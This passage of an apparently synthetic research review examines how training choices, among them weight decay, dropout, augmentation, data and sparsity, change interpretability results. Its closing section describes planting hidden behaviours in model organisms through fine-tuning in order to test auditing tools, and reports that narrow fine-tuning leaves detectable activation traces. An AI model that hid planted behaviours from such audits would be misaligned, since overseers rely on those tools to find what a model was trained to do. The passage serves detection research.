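| Adam, coupled decay | 24% | 1.378 |
| Adam, coupled decay balanced for each neuron | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 |

Most of the unused neurons were in the first two of six blocks, where about half the neurons ended up unused. A researcher who studied only the model with coupled decay could have concluded that early layers of language models need few neurons. The AdamW model, which predicts text better, doesn't support that conclusion.

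AdamW doesn't always prevent the problem. In a one-layer transformer with 4,096 MLP neurons, the ratio was 0.61 under AdamW when the decay applied to every parameter, including the normalization layers. Late in training, the gradients had become so small that Adam's constant $\epsilon$, normally negligible, dominated the denominator of the update. Neurons with the smallest gradients then took smaller steps and could not offset the decay. When Sager and colleagues applied decay only to the weight matrices, the ratio averaged 0.82. So a description of a training recipe should include the form and strength of the decay and which parameters it applies to. In these small networks, the choice of which parameters to decay made about as much difference as many changes that researchers do report.

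### Weight decay and sparse autoencoders

Weight decay can also affect how well an interpretability tool works on a network. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* describes 64 small vision transformers trained with varied hyperparameters to recognize traffic signs. Of these hyperparameters, weight decay had the largest influence on the behavior of sparse autoencoders.

A further comparison varied weight decay with other settings matched. As decay rose past about 0.01, the SAEs changed abruptly from reusing the same small set of features to using a diverse set. Across the 64 models, the SAEs better preserved the classifier's performance in deep layers when more of their features had a single recognizable meaning and fewer were dead (never active).

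If this holds up, a researcher who trains an SAE on a model with very little weight decay might find a handful of features and conclude that the model represents only a handful of concepts. But the conference site gives only an abstract, without effect sizes or the number of seeds, so the result is more useful as a warning than as a rule. The 0.01 figure in particular may not transfer to other models, because the same value has a stronger effect with a higher learning rate or longer training.

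The features an SAE learns can also vary substantially with its own seed and training choices, according to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. A sweep over vision models therefore needs several SAEs per model. Otherwise, a difference between two SAEs could be mistaken for an effect of weight decay.

### Weight decay and probes

Better evidence on probes comes from much larger models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained groups of Llama-2 and OLMo-2 language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The models within each group differed only in weight decay. Han and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news articles by four topics.

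Probes were generally more accurate on models trained with more weight decay, at every layer and in all five groups. Small reversals in the trend could be seed variation, since each group had one model per decay value. Han and colleagues conclude that weight decay makes representations more linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the activations by class more accurately.

Probe accuracy therefore depends partly on how a model arranges information, as well as on whether the information is there. Suppose a linear probe for sentiment reaches 90% in one model and 80% in another. The second model may contain just as much information about sentiment, but in a form that needs a curved boundary. If the models also differ in weight decay, researchers can't attribute the gap to architecture or training data. They can retrain both models with the same decay or, if that isn't possible,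 add a small nonlinear probe. If the gap closes with the nonlinear probe, that suggests the models differed in how they arranged the information.

Accuracy on the original task is a poor way to detect the effects of changing weight decay. In the OLMo-2 models trained longest, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly worsened validation loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, yet the model with higher decay did better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that linear separability helps with fine-tuning, but they describe the link as correlational.

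They also counted how many independent directions make up 95% of the total strength of each attention-head matrix. Raising the weight decay to 1.0 roughly halved this number for the matrices that select which tokens a head attends to, but hardly changed it for those that determine what information the head passes on. At the common setting of 0.1, the number was close to its maximum for both kinds. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads are more repeatable across seeds with AdamW's weight decay than without it. The two results may be connected, but nobody has tested this.

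### Weight decay and superposition

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition is a common explanation for why single units respond to several unrelated things.

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose the network measures how far the activation points in each feature's direction and replaces negative readings with zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at a time, and otherwise causes interference.

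Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that weight decay controls the amount of superposition in a small model. The model had to compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions and then recover them, with some features appearing more often than others. A feature counted as represented if its vector was longer than 0.5, where a length near 1 means the model represents it well. With strong decay, the model represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, and dropped the rest. With weak decay, it represented far more. This held for several distributions of feature frequency.

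A plausible reason is that a rare feature seldom produces a gradient, while weight decay shrinks its vector at every step. That would be the same balance of gradient and decay that determined which neurons stayed in use in the addition network.

In a model like this, a researcher could easily mistake what is largely an effect of strong weight decay for a property of the data. Each represented feature gets nearly its own direction, so the network looks easy to interpret. But it has also discarded the rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

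It is uncertain how far this extends to language models. To get the strongest superposition, Liu and colleagues used a negative decay, which pushes the length of every feature's vector toward 1 and isn't used in ordinary training. Treating each token as a feature, they also found strong superposition in all four families of language models they examined, without negative decay. They did not study why, though they suggest that the usual training loss for language models may contribute. The toy model results are therefore a good reason to vary weight decay when testing a claim about superposition, but they don't show that more decay would remove superposition from a language model.

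### Did dropout cause backup heads?

In the indirect-object task described earlier, name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that disabling those heads in GPT-2 small makes other heads start copying the name. These backup name movers copy little when the regular ones are working.

Backups can make an important head look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of the correct name, and the backups add 2 points when a researcher disables it, so the score falls by only 1. In a model without backups, disabling an identical head would lower the score by the full 3 points. If some part of the training recipe produces backups, it will distort any comparison of ablation results between models trained by different recipes.

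Dropout was an early, tentative explanation for backup components. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and a network whose activations are randomly set to zero during training should do better if it has a spare for each important part. This explanation makes sense for GPT-2, but if it is correct, models trained without dropout should have weaker backups or none.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that Google DeepMind had trained without any form of dropout. They gave it the beginnings of factual statements and measured how much each layer directly contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer. Then they ablated one attention layer, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured the contributions again. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed substantially more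 after the ablation and partly made up for the loss, as layer 20 did when they ablated layer 18. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less.

One such model is enough to show that dropout is not necessary for self-repair. The comparison can't show that dropout played no part in GPT-2 small, because almost everything else differed too:

| | Wang and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
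|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Chinchilla type, 7 billion parameters |
| Dropout in training | Yes | No |
| Task | Choosing the right name | Recalling facts |
| What they disabled | Individual heads | A whole attention layer |
| Replacement values | Averages over similar sentences | Outputs from other prompts |

Dropout might still make backups more common or more effective, and the two studies might concern different mechanisms. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution. They found self-repair throughout, but it was incomplete, and it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes more than made up for the loss. They traced part of it to a sparse set of neurons that changes its behaviour after the ablation,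 and part to the final normalization, which needs no backup components.

Normalization divides the running total in the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the total is 3 in the direction of the correct answer and 4 in an unrelated direction, so its size is 5 and the normalized answer score is 3/5, or 0.60. If a researcher disables a head that had added 1 in each direction, the totals fall to 2 and 3, the size falls to about 3.6, and the score falls to 0.55. If the size had stayed at 5, the score would have fallen to 0.40. Dividing by a smaller number offsets most of the damage, which makes the network appear to have repaired itself. A model with normalization would show this effect under almost any training recipe, with or without dropout.

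To measure what dropout contributes, a team would have to train the same model with and without it, using several seeds for each, then disable heads with the same role and compare how much the models recover. Sager and colleagues did something similar in their addition network, where dropout was the only change. Dropping 10% of activations raised the participation ratio from about 0.60 to 0.95, and dropping 50% raised it to 0.99, so dropout can spread a computation over more neurons. It also raised average accuracy over a range of random deletions from 0.67 to between 0.79 and 0.82. But a network trained with credit equalization averaged 0.77 without ever losing a neuron during training, so robustness to deletion is weak evidence that a network was trained with dropout.

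### Recipes chosen to make circuits readable

Researchers can also choose a training recipe to make a network more readable. In November 2025, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each AdamW step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with so few connections is less likely to mix unrelated concepts.

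They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, with every other component fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. Two neurons detect quotation marks and distinguish single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

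For a given total number of weights, though, sparser models predict code less well, and Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The circuits also come from networks trained to have small circuits, so they don't show that an ordinary model closes strings in the same way, although it might. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this by training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations, and describe the results as preliminary.

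Making circuits more compact doesn't necessarily make individual neurons easier to interpret, either. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained vision transformers with an extra loss term that encourages related units to be close together. The circuits became more concentrated, but individual neurons were no more likely to stand for a single concept.

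A more basic objection is that the model may not use the extracted circuits. The search for a small circuit is itself an optimization, so it can pick components whose errors happen to cancel, or give a component a role it doesn't have in the full network. An independent replication on short English stories found signs of this. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 components that did a nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy. In that task, "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones. On a sensible task about pronouns, many of the circuits failed on a type of sentence they hadn't been fitted to, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Repeating the search on the same model with another seed could also give a circuit that behaved quite differently.

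Gao and colleagues found that disabling only the components in a circuit severely damages the full model's performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those components, but not that they do the same thing in the full model as in the circuit.

Their best evidence on that point comes from a circuit that determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested the full model on longer lists, and it did fail. Correctly predicting how the whole network behaves on inputs that weren't used in the search is much harder to do by accident than reaching a low loss on the original task. But this result supports only the bracket circuit, and each of the other circuits would need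 a similar test. The sixteenfold difference in size would need one too, because a search that exploits cancelling errors might do so to a different extent in sparse and ordinary models.

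## Vary augmentation, training data and objective

Changing weight decay or the optimizer leaves the training examples the same, but changing the augmentation, training data or objective can also change the task, because these determine what there is to learn. For instance, a network trained on grey photographs will probably have no colour detectors. It would be a mistake to attribute their absence to the architecture, since it comes from the data.

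These choices also lack natural units, so nobody knows in advance whether doubling the noise in the training images is a large change or a trivial one. The evidence here concerns the main training run. Fine-tuning data and the inputs that researchers give a circuit-finding tool raise separate problems.

### How far to move an augmentation

He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, measured how far augmentation moves a network's internal representation and compared that with the effect of a new seed. They showed each trained network the same 10,000 unaltered test images and recorded the activations of one layer. Each image is then a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the layer as a whole is a cloud of 10,000 points. To compare two networks, they centred both clouds, scaled them to the same overall size, and rotated or reflected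 one to match the other as closely as possible. The mismatch that remains is the shape distance:

$$\rho = \arccos\left(\max_O \operatorname{Tr}\left[Z_2^{\top} Z_1 O\right]\right)$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the centred and scaled activations, and $O$ is any rotation or reflection. The distance is an angle. When the two sets of activations coincide, the trace is 1, so the distance is zero.

If one network places four images at the corners of a square and another places them at the corners of a larger, tilted square, the distance is zero. If the second network instead places them at the corners of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, the distance is about 18 degrees.

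The augmentation they studied most closely adds random noise to a square patch of each training image. They trained networks with three seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the noise strength $s$, which is the standard deviation of the noise. For seeds $i$ and $j$, write $X_0$ for a network trained without noise and $X_s$ for one trained with it. They compared two averages:

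$$D_{\text{aug}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho(X_0^{(i)}, X_s^{(i)}) + \rho(X_0^{(j)}, X_s^{(j)})\right]$$

$$D_{\text{seed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho(X_0^{(i)}, X_0^{(j)}) + \rho(X_s^{(i)}, X_s^{(j)})\right]$$

$D_{\text{aug}}$ is the effect of adding noise while the seed stays the same. $D_{\text{seed}}$ is the average distance between refits, which a team subtracts to calculate the excess distance between two recipes.

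At low noise strengths the two distances were similar. They began to differ at around $s = 0.2$, both in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and in a small vision transformer. Above that strength, adding noise changed the last layer before the output more than changing the seed did.

Comparing augmentation strengths of 0.05 and 0.1 would mostly repeat the seed test. To test whether a finding holds under a real change in augmentation, a team should include strengths well above 0.2, the point of separation, with several seeds at each. That value comes from one kind of noise, one small dataset and three seeds, so a team working with other images should measure its own.

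A change smaller than seed variation can still be systematic. He and colleagues fixed the seed and fitted a linear model that predicted the noise level a left-out network was trained with, using only that network's aligned activations. If the team looks only at overall distance, it can therefore miss a small, consistent effect in the sweep.

He and colleagues also state that the two distances become equal as the noise approaches zero, but the formulas don't imply this. With no noise and perfectly repeatable training, the two networks that share a seed would be identical, so $D_{\text{aug}}$ would be zero. The distances can become equal only if a trace of noise changes the trained network as much as a new seed would. Other researchers have observed this kind of instability early in training. If it is common, giving both arms of a comparison the same seed does little to cancel seed variation,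 and the team needs several seeds anyway.

The kind of augmentation matters as well as the strength. He et al. trained ResNet-18 with eight kinds, including rotation, cropping, colour changes and blanked-out squares, at four strengths each, and measured the angle between the directions in which each pair of kinds moved the representation. Most angles were between about 60 and 81 degrees. Two random directions in such a high-dimensional space would almost always be very close to 90 degrees apart, so the effects overlap somewhat but are mostly distinct. A finding that holds under stronger cropping may therefore not hold under colour changes. A team that can test only two augmentations would learn more from a pair with a wide angle between them.

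### Patch decoding in public models

Shape distance can show that a layer has changed, but not whether a particular tool still works on it. Schaffer and colleagues tested one tool, patch decoding, on 25 public image classifiers and 41 models that match images with text.

This tool scores each image patch for the correct class. Schaffer and colleagues applied it near the end of each network and averaged the scores separately over the object patches and the background patches. Their measure is the share of images in which the object's average is higher. They call a model aligned if this share is at least two thirds, and inverted if it is less than a third.

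| Model | Training images | Object patches score higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | ImageNet-1k | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 98.4% | 89.7% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 92.2% | 95.6% |

B and S stand for the base and small sizes, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. ImageNet-1k contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-21k is a much larger collection. DeiT models are vision transformers trained with a recipe designed for smaller datasets.

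Sharpness-aware minimization replaces the usual goal of a low loss at the current weights $w$ with a low loss at the worst point nearby:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le r} \ell(w + \epsilon)$$

In practice, each step first moves the weights a short distance $r$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

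The public models don't isolate sharpness-aware minimization as cleanly as the contrast between 98.4% and 6.4% suggests, because the first model was also trained on ImageNet-21k. The model in the second row of the table is a fairer match, since it was trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the gap is just as large. But its weights are labeled "augreg", which refers to a recipe with added augmentation and regularization, and the sharpness-aware model's label doesn't include that term. Schaffer and colleagues also describe the classifiers as varying in architecture, loss, augmentation and optimizer. The comparison therefore shows that something in the recipe matters a great deal, but not that sharpness-aware minimization is responsible.

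The DeiT models are even harder to interpret. DeiT-S/16 and the ordinary ViT-S/16 are the same size and were trained on the same images, but their results are nearly opposite, which again suggests that the training recipe has an effect. Yet DeiT-B/16 is aligned. Either the recipe works differently at different sizes, or chance plays a part, since each row is a single training run. Chance is less likely to explain the whole table, because all twelve ordinary ViT classifiers were aligned, eleven of them above 97%, while both sharpness-aware models were inverted.

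Schaffer and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations, activation size and choice of layer. A patch could score low because its activations are large and point slightly the wrong way, so they repeated the measurement using direction alone. The sharpness-aware ViT-B/16 rose only from 6.4% to 8.4%. They also checked both the last layer and the one before it, and every model they compared stayed in the same category.

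A single percentage can hide differences between classes. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, a large model trained mostly without labels, animals were inverted while other objects were neither aligned nor inverted. A researcher who tested the tool only on pictures of dogs would therefore misjudge how it handles furniture.

Contrastive image-text models, such as CLIP, learn to give similar vectors to an image and its caption, and different vectors to an image and a caption that don't match. For these models, Schaffer and colleagues compared each patch with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. All 41 models were inverted, with scores from 1.5% to 22.5%.

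The most obvious possible cause is the contrastive loss, which makes all the captions in a batch compete for each image. To test this, Schaffer and colleagues trained a model with a loss computed separately for each image-caption pair. It scored 22.5%, compared with 5.7% for a model trained with the usual loss that had the same architecture, the same dataset size and about the same amount of training. Removing the competition may have weakened the inversion but didn't reverse it. The new run also used different weight decay and Adam settings, so even this modest difference may not come from the loss.

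### Changing only the data

Image-text models differ from classifiers in both their data and their objective. Schaffer and colleagues separated the two with artificial images, which let them change the data and keep everything else fixed. Each image was a square of random noise, 20 pixels wide, with an object 8 pixels wide somewhere in it. For classification, the object's pixels followed one of 10 or 20 patterns with random variation. For contrastive training, each object came with a matching vector in place of a caption.

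The most important setting was the ratio of variation in the object's pixels to variation in the background's. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the object varied much less than the background and inverted when it varied much more, and they were usually neither when the ratio was near 1. Contrastive models tended to be aligned near a ratio of 1 and inverted at both extremes.

These results come from 198 classifiers and 232 contrastive models, with the same architecture and optimizer within each group. Changing the data distribution alone can therefore reverse this tool's results. Neither objective always produces the same result, although the public image-text models might suggest otherwise. The two groups are harder to compare with each other because the contrastive models used weight decay and a different optimizer, learning rate and batch size.

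The data made one outcome more likely but didn't determine it. Schaffer and colleagues trained every setting with three seeds, and in one contrastive setting the seeds produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one that was neither. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often a recipe produces each outcome. If 80% of a recipe's networks are aligned, three networks trained with different random seeds will all be aligned only about half the time.

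The earlier proof about a one-layer transformer explains how this is possible. In a simplified version, each patch carries some evidence $t$ for a class. Attention multiplies that evidence by a number $\alpha$ as it copies it to the summary token, and the classification layer divides by $\alpha$, so the summary token gives the right answer whatever $\alpha$ is. But a researcher who applies the classification layer directly to a patch gets $t/\alpha$, plus an amount that is the same for every patch.

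If an object patch has evidence 3 and a background patch has evidence 1, an $\alpha$ of 2 gives them scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so the object stands out. An $\alpha$ of −2 gives −1.5 and −0.5, so the background scores higher. An $\alpha$ of 100 gives 0.03 and 0.01, so the map is almost flat. In the full proof, every positive $\alpha$ and every $\alpha$ of −1 or below gives exactly the same outputs.

The training loss doesn't distinguish between these solutions, so something else must determine which one a network reaches, such as the initial weights or the optimizer's path. Weight decay might favour some values of $\alpha$ over others, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the artificial-image classifiers were trained without it and still reached both kinds of solution. The proof doesn't predict which solution a real network will reach, but it does mean that an inverted map isn't a sign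 of a faulty classifier. Anyone using patch decoding should first check the model on images with known object outlines.

### Units that match human concepts

Researchers have asked for years which training choices make individual units easier to understand. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave an early answer for convolutional networks. They collected images in which people had outlined objects, parts, textures, colours and other concepts. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that people had labelled with a concept:

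$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A unit counted as a detector if the intersection over union between the pixels it marked and the pixels the concept covered exceeded 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. For example, if a unit marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 60, and 10 pixels overlap, the ratio is 10/150, or 0.067, and the unit qualifies.

They then varied how they trained AlexNet, an older network, to recognize places. Three runs with new random seeds produced similar numbers of detectors, which gave a baseline for judging the other changes. Without dropout, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. With batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard range during training, it had far fewer detectors. All versions were between 49.2% and 50.5% accurate. However, they trained only one network with each of these two changes,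 and batch normalization is arguably part of the architecture.

The training task and data had large effects too. Among networks with the same AlexNet architecture, those that learned from unlabelled images had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected given that its input had no colour.

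Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the representation, so that concepts no longer line up with single units. They had already found that randomly rotating a layer removed 80% of its distinct detectors, although the rotated layer held the same information and could support the same classifications. The shape distance between the original and rotated layers is zero, so a team making claims about units should not rely on it to decide whether a change in the training recipe mattered.

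Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, repeated this kind of sweep without human labels. For each unit, they used a separate vision model to compare the 50 images that activated it most. A unit's clarity is the average similarity among those images. Redundancy measures how closely each unit resembles its nearest neighbour in the layer. In user studies, the clarity score agreed well with people's judgements.

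They trained two ResNets and two versions of VGG-13, an older convolutional design, on 26 ImageNet classes. With 40% dropout, clarity rose from 41.8% to 47.1% in VGG-13 and from 35.5% to 39.6% in the version with batch normalization. Redundancy rose as well. The ResNets barely changed. The VGG-13 results fit the AlexNet result, where dropout was also associated with units that respond to whole objects, but the ResNet results suggest that the effect is specific to some architectures.

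For augmentation, Dreyer and colleagues report no clear trend in most cases. Their clarity scores are:

| Network | No augmentation | Crops and flips | Also rotation and sharpness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 34.3% | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.6% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 45.3% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.9% | 44.9% | 46.7% |

Only the first row shows a sizeable change, which affects the conclusion about batch normalization. With crops and flips, batch normalization appears to lower clarity by about 6 points, in line with what Bau and colleagues found. Without augmentation, the difference disappears. A team that tested only one augmentation setting would have reported either a general effect or no effect, depending on the setting.

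The small differences in the ResNet-50 row are probably noise. Dreyer and colleagues appear to have used the same recipe to train a ResNet-50 for several of their comparisons, and the clarity of these models ranged from 44.3% to 47.7%.

Dreyer and colleagues' results on training time are a good argument for running controlled sweeps rather than comparing public models. The public version of ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer units. But when they trained their own networks for longer and changed little else, clarity fell slightly in ResNet-34, from 45.7% to 43.3%, and hardly changed in VGG-13. They suggest that networks may overfit a small set of classes, which could explain the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that public versions of a model can differ in much more than training time.

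Changing the objective had the largest effect. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations raised ResNet-34's clarity from 45.0% to 60.2% and lowered its redundancy from 84.4% to 44.8%. As with the sparse language models of Gao and colleagues, the training favored the property that the researchers then measured, so the result is weak evidence of how clear units are in ordinary networks.

### Data that reward looking back

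The training data can determine whether a transformer gets answers from its input (in-context learning) or stores them in its weights. The two strategies need different circuits, so a researcher who finds one of them should know which strategy the data encouraged.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built a task that either strategy can solve. The network saw eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth that it had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label. Three others showed a second character, so that repeating the most common label wouldn't work.

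After training, two tests distinguished the strategies. In the first, the characters were new and had random labels of 0 or 1, so the model could learn the labels only from the context. In the second, the characters had their usual labels but the final character didn't appear in the context, so the model had to rely on its weights to label it.

More bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less use of the weights. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Giving each character several possible labels also favoured in-context learning, as did showing more varied drawings of each one. These changes probably work because they make memorizing labels harder or less useful.

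Skewed data have a less simple effect. Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the character at rank $x$ following a power law:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{a}}$$

At $a = 0$, all 12,800 characters are equally common. At $a = 1$, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data, and the rarest appears about once in 128,000 images. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow the $a = 1$ pattern.

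With no skew, the networks learned only from context. As the skew increased, they lost that ability and memorized the common characters. Near $a = 1$, they stored common characters in their weights and used the context for new ones. Rare characters in skewed data therefore encourage learning from context, and common ones encourage memorization. Chan and colleagues note that the best balance could be at a different skew under another training regime.

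Learning from context also depended on architecture. Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on the same sequences as the transformer, matched them to it in depth and number of parameters, and searched over their hyperparameters. None learned from context. This supports a claim about architecture much better than a comparison of two public models would, because the search tested whether different hyperparameters could close the gap.

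### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps, but *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained for up to 50 million. In-context learning appeared and then gradually disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying from the context would have worked throughout training. A researcher who examined the network early could have found a circuit for in-context learning that the finished network no longer relied on.

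Deeper models didn't reliably keep the ability. More characters made it fade more slowly. A moderate skew of $a = 1$ delayed both its appearance and its loss, and at $a = 2$ it never appeared.

Regularization had a stronger effect. When Singh and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which penalizes large weights much as weight decay does, in-context learning stopped fading over the period they tested. The networks' ability to recall labels from their weights faded instead. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again, and recall from the weights didn't replace it. Comparing only no penalty with a very strong one would therefore have missed the benefit of a moderate penalty.

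Weight decay reduced the fading when applied to the MLP layers or to the network that processes the images, but not when applied to the attention layers alone. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the two strategies compete, since earlier work suggests that MLP layers store remembered associations, and penalizing those layers would weaken the strategy that relies on them. They ran each experiment with only two seeds, but the results were similar for both.

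In the mathematical model from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), in-context learning never fades without regularization, but an L2 penalty on the attention head can make it fade once the network has memorized enough. In the transformers of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, it faded without any penalty. The model leaves out most of a transformer, and according to the paper, the effect of regularization on each part of a real one is hard to separate. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that more weight decay always preserves in-context learning.

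*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) also revises the description of what takes over. It reports that the network moves to a hybrid strategy, using associations stored in its weights to pick the right label from those in the context. In-context learning and the hybrid strategy coexist for a long time, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The two tests used on the 2023 networks seemed to cover both possible strategies but missed the hybrid. It probably explains why those networks improved so slowly on the test of stored associations, since the correct label never appeared in that test's context.

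*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews one explanation for the timing, which is that looking at the context is at first more accurate than recall for rare classes, but recall becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of each class. The paper also describes a case where varying the range of regression problems in the training data changed the method the finished transformers used to solve new problems in context.

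During training, networks can shift from relying on context to relying on their weights, or the reverse. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks that classified handwritten characters moved from context to weights, as before. Networks that predicted points on a sine wave relied on their weights first and relied more on context later. Comparing two recipes at a single training step could therefore reveal the in-context circuit in only one of them, even if both develop it at some point. Saving copies throughout training and running the behavioural tests on each would show whether the recipe changed the circuit or only its timing.

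## Vary how a test model was fine-tuned

Researchers who build a tool for finding hidden behaviours can't score it on ordinary models, because nobody has a list of the behaviours it ought to find. So they plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model (training it further on new data) and check whether the tool finds it. These test models, called model organisms, have training recipes too. If some recipes make the planted behaviour easy to find and others don't, a tool's score depends partly on the recipe.

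### Three ways to plant a behaviour

Suppose a team wants a model that recommends Italian food whenever someone asks what to cook. It can choose from three common kinds of training data:

- Demonstrations: chat transcripts in which the assistant recommends Italian dishes.
- Synthetic documents: articles, advertisements and the like, written by another model, that mention the behaviour or take a false fact for granted.
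- Preference pairs: two answers to the same question, one with Italian food and one without. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

The usual method for preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

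where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_0$ those of the model it started from, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Only the difference between the two answers counts, so the model gains little from whatever they share, such as being about food. Demonstrations and documents reward the model for predicting everything in the text, including its subject and style. This alone is a reason to expect different internals from models that behave alike.

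### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

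$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$. They turned this average into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a model as the model reads a short repetitive prompt, then records the model's prediction for the next word. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the texts were unrelated to finance. When they steered the same model with the difference, it answered a request for a joke with tips on high-growth stocks.

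They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent identified at least the general topic for 91% of the organisms after prompting the models up to five times. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by leaning toward cake all the time. To test this, they removed the organism's shift along the direction $\bar\delta$ and put back the original model's value:

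$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

$P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. In all three models tested, replacing the part along $\bar\delta$ made the organism worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In two of them, it also made the organism better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing activations along unrelated directions also had that effect.

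Broad chat training left few or no such traces. A tool that relies on them could therefore do very well on narrowly fine-tuned model organisms but poorly on a model that learned an unwanted behavior during its normal training.

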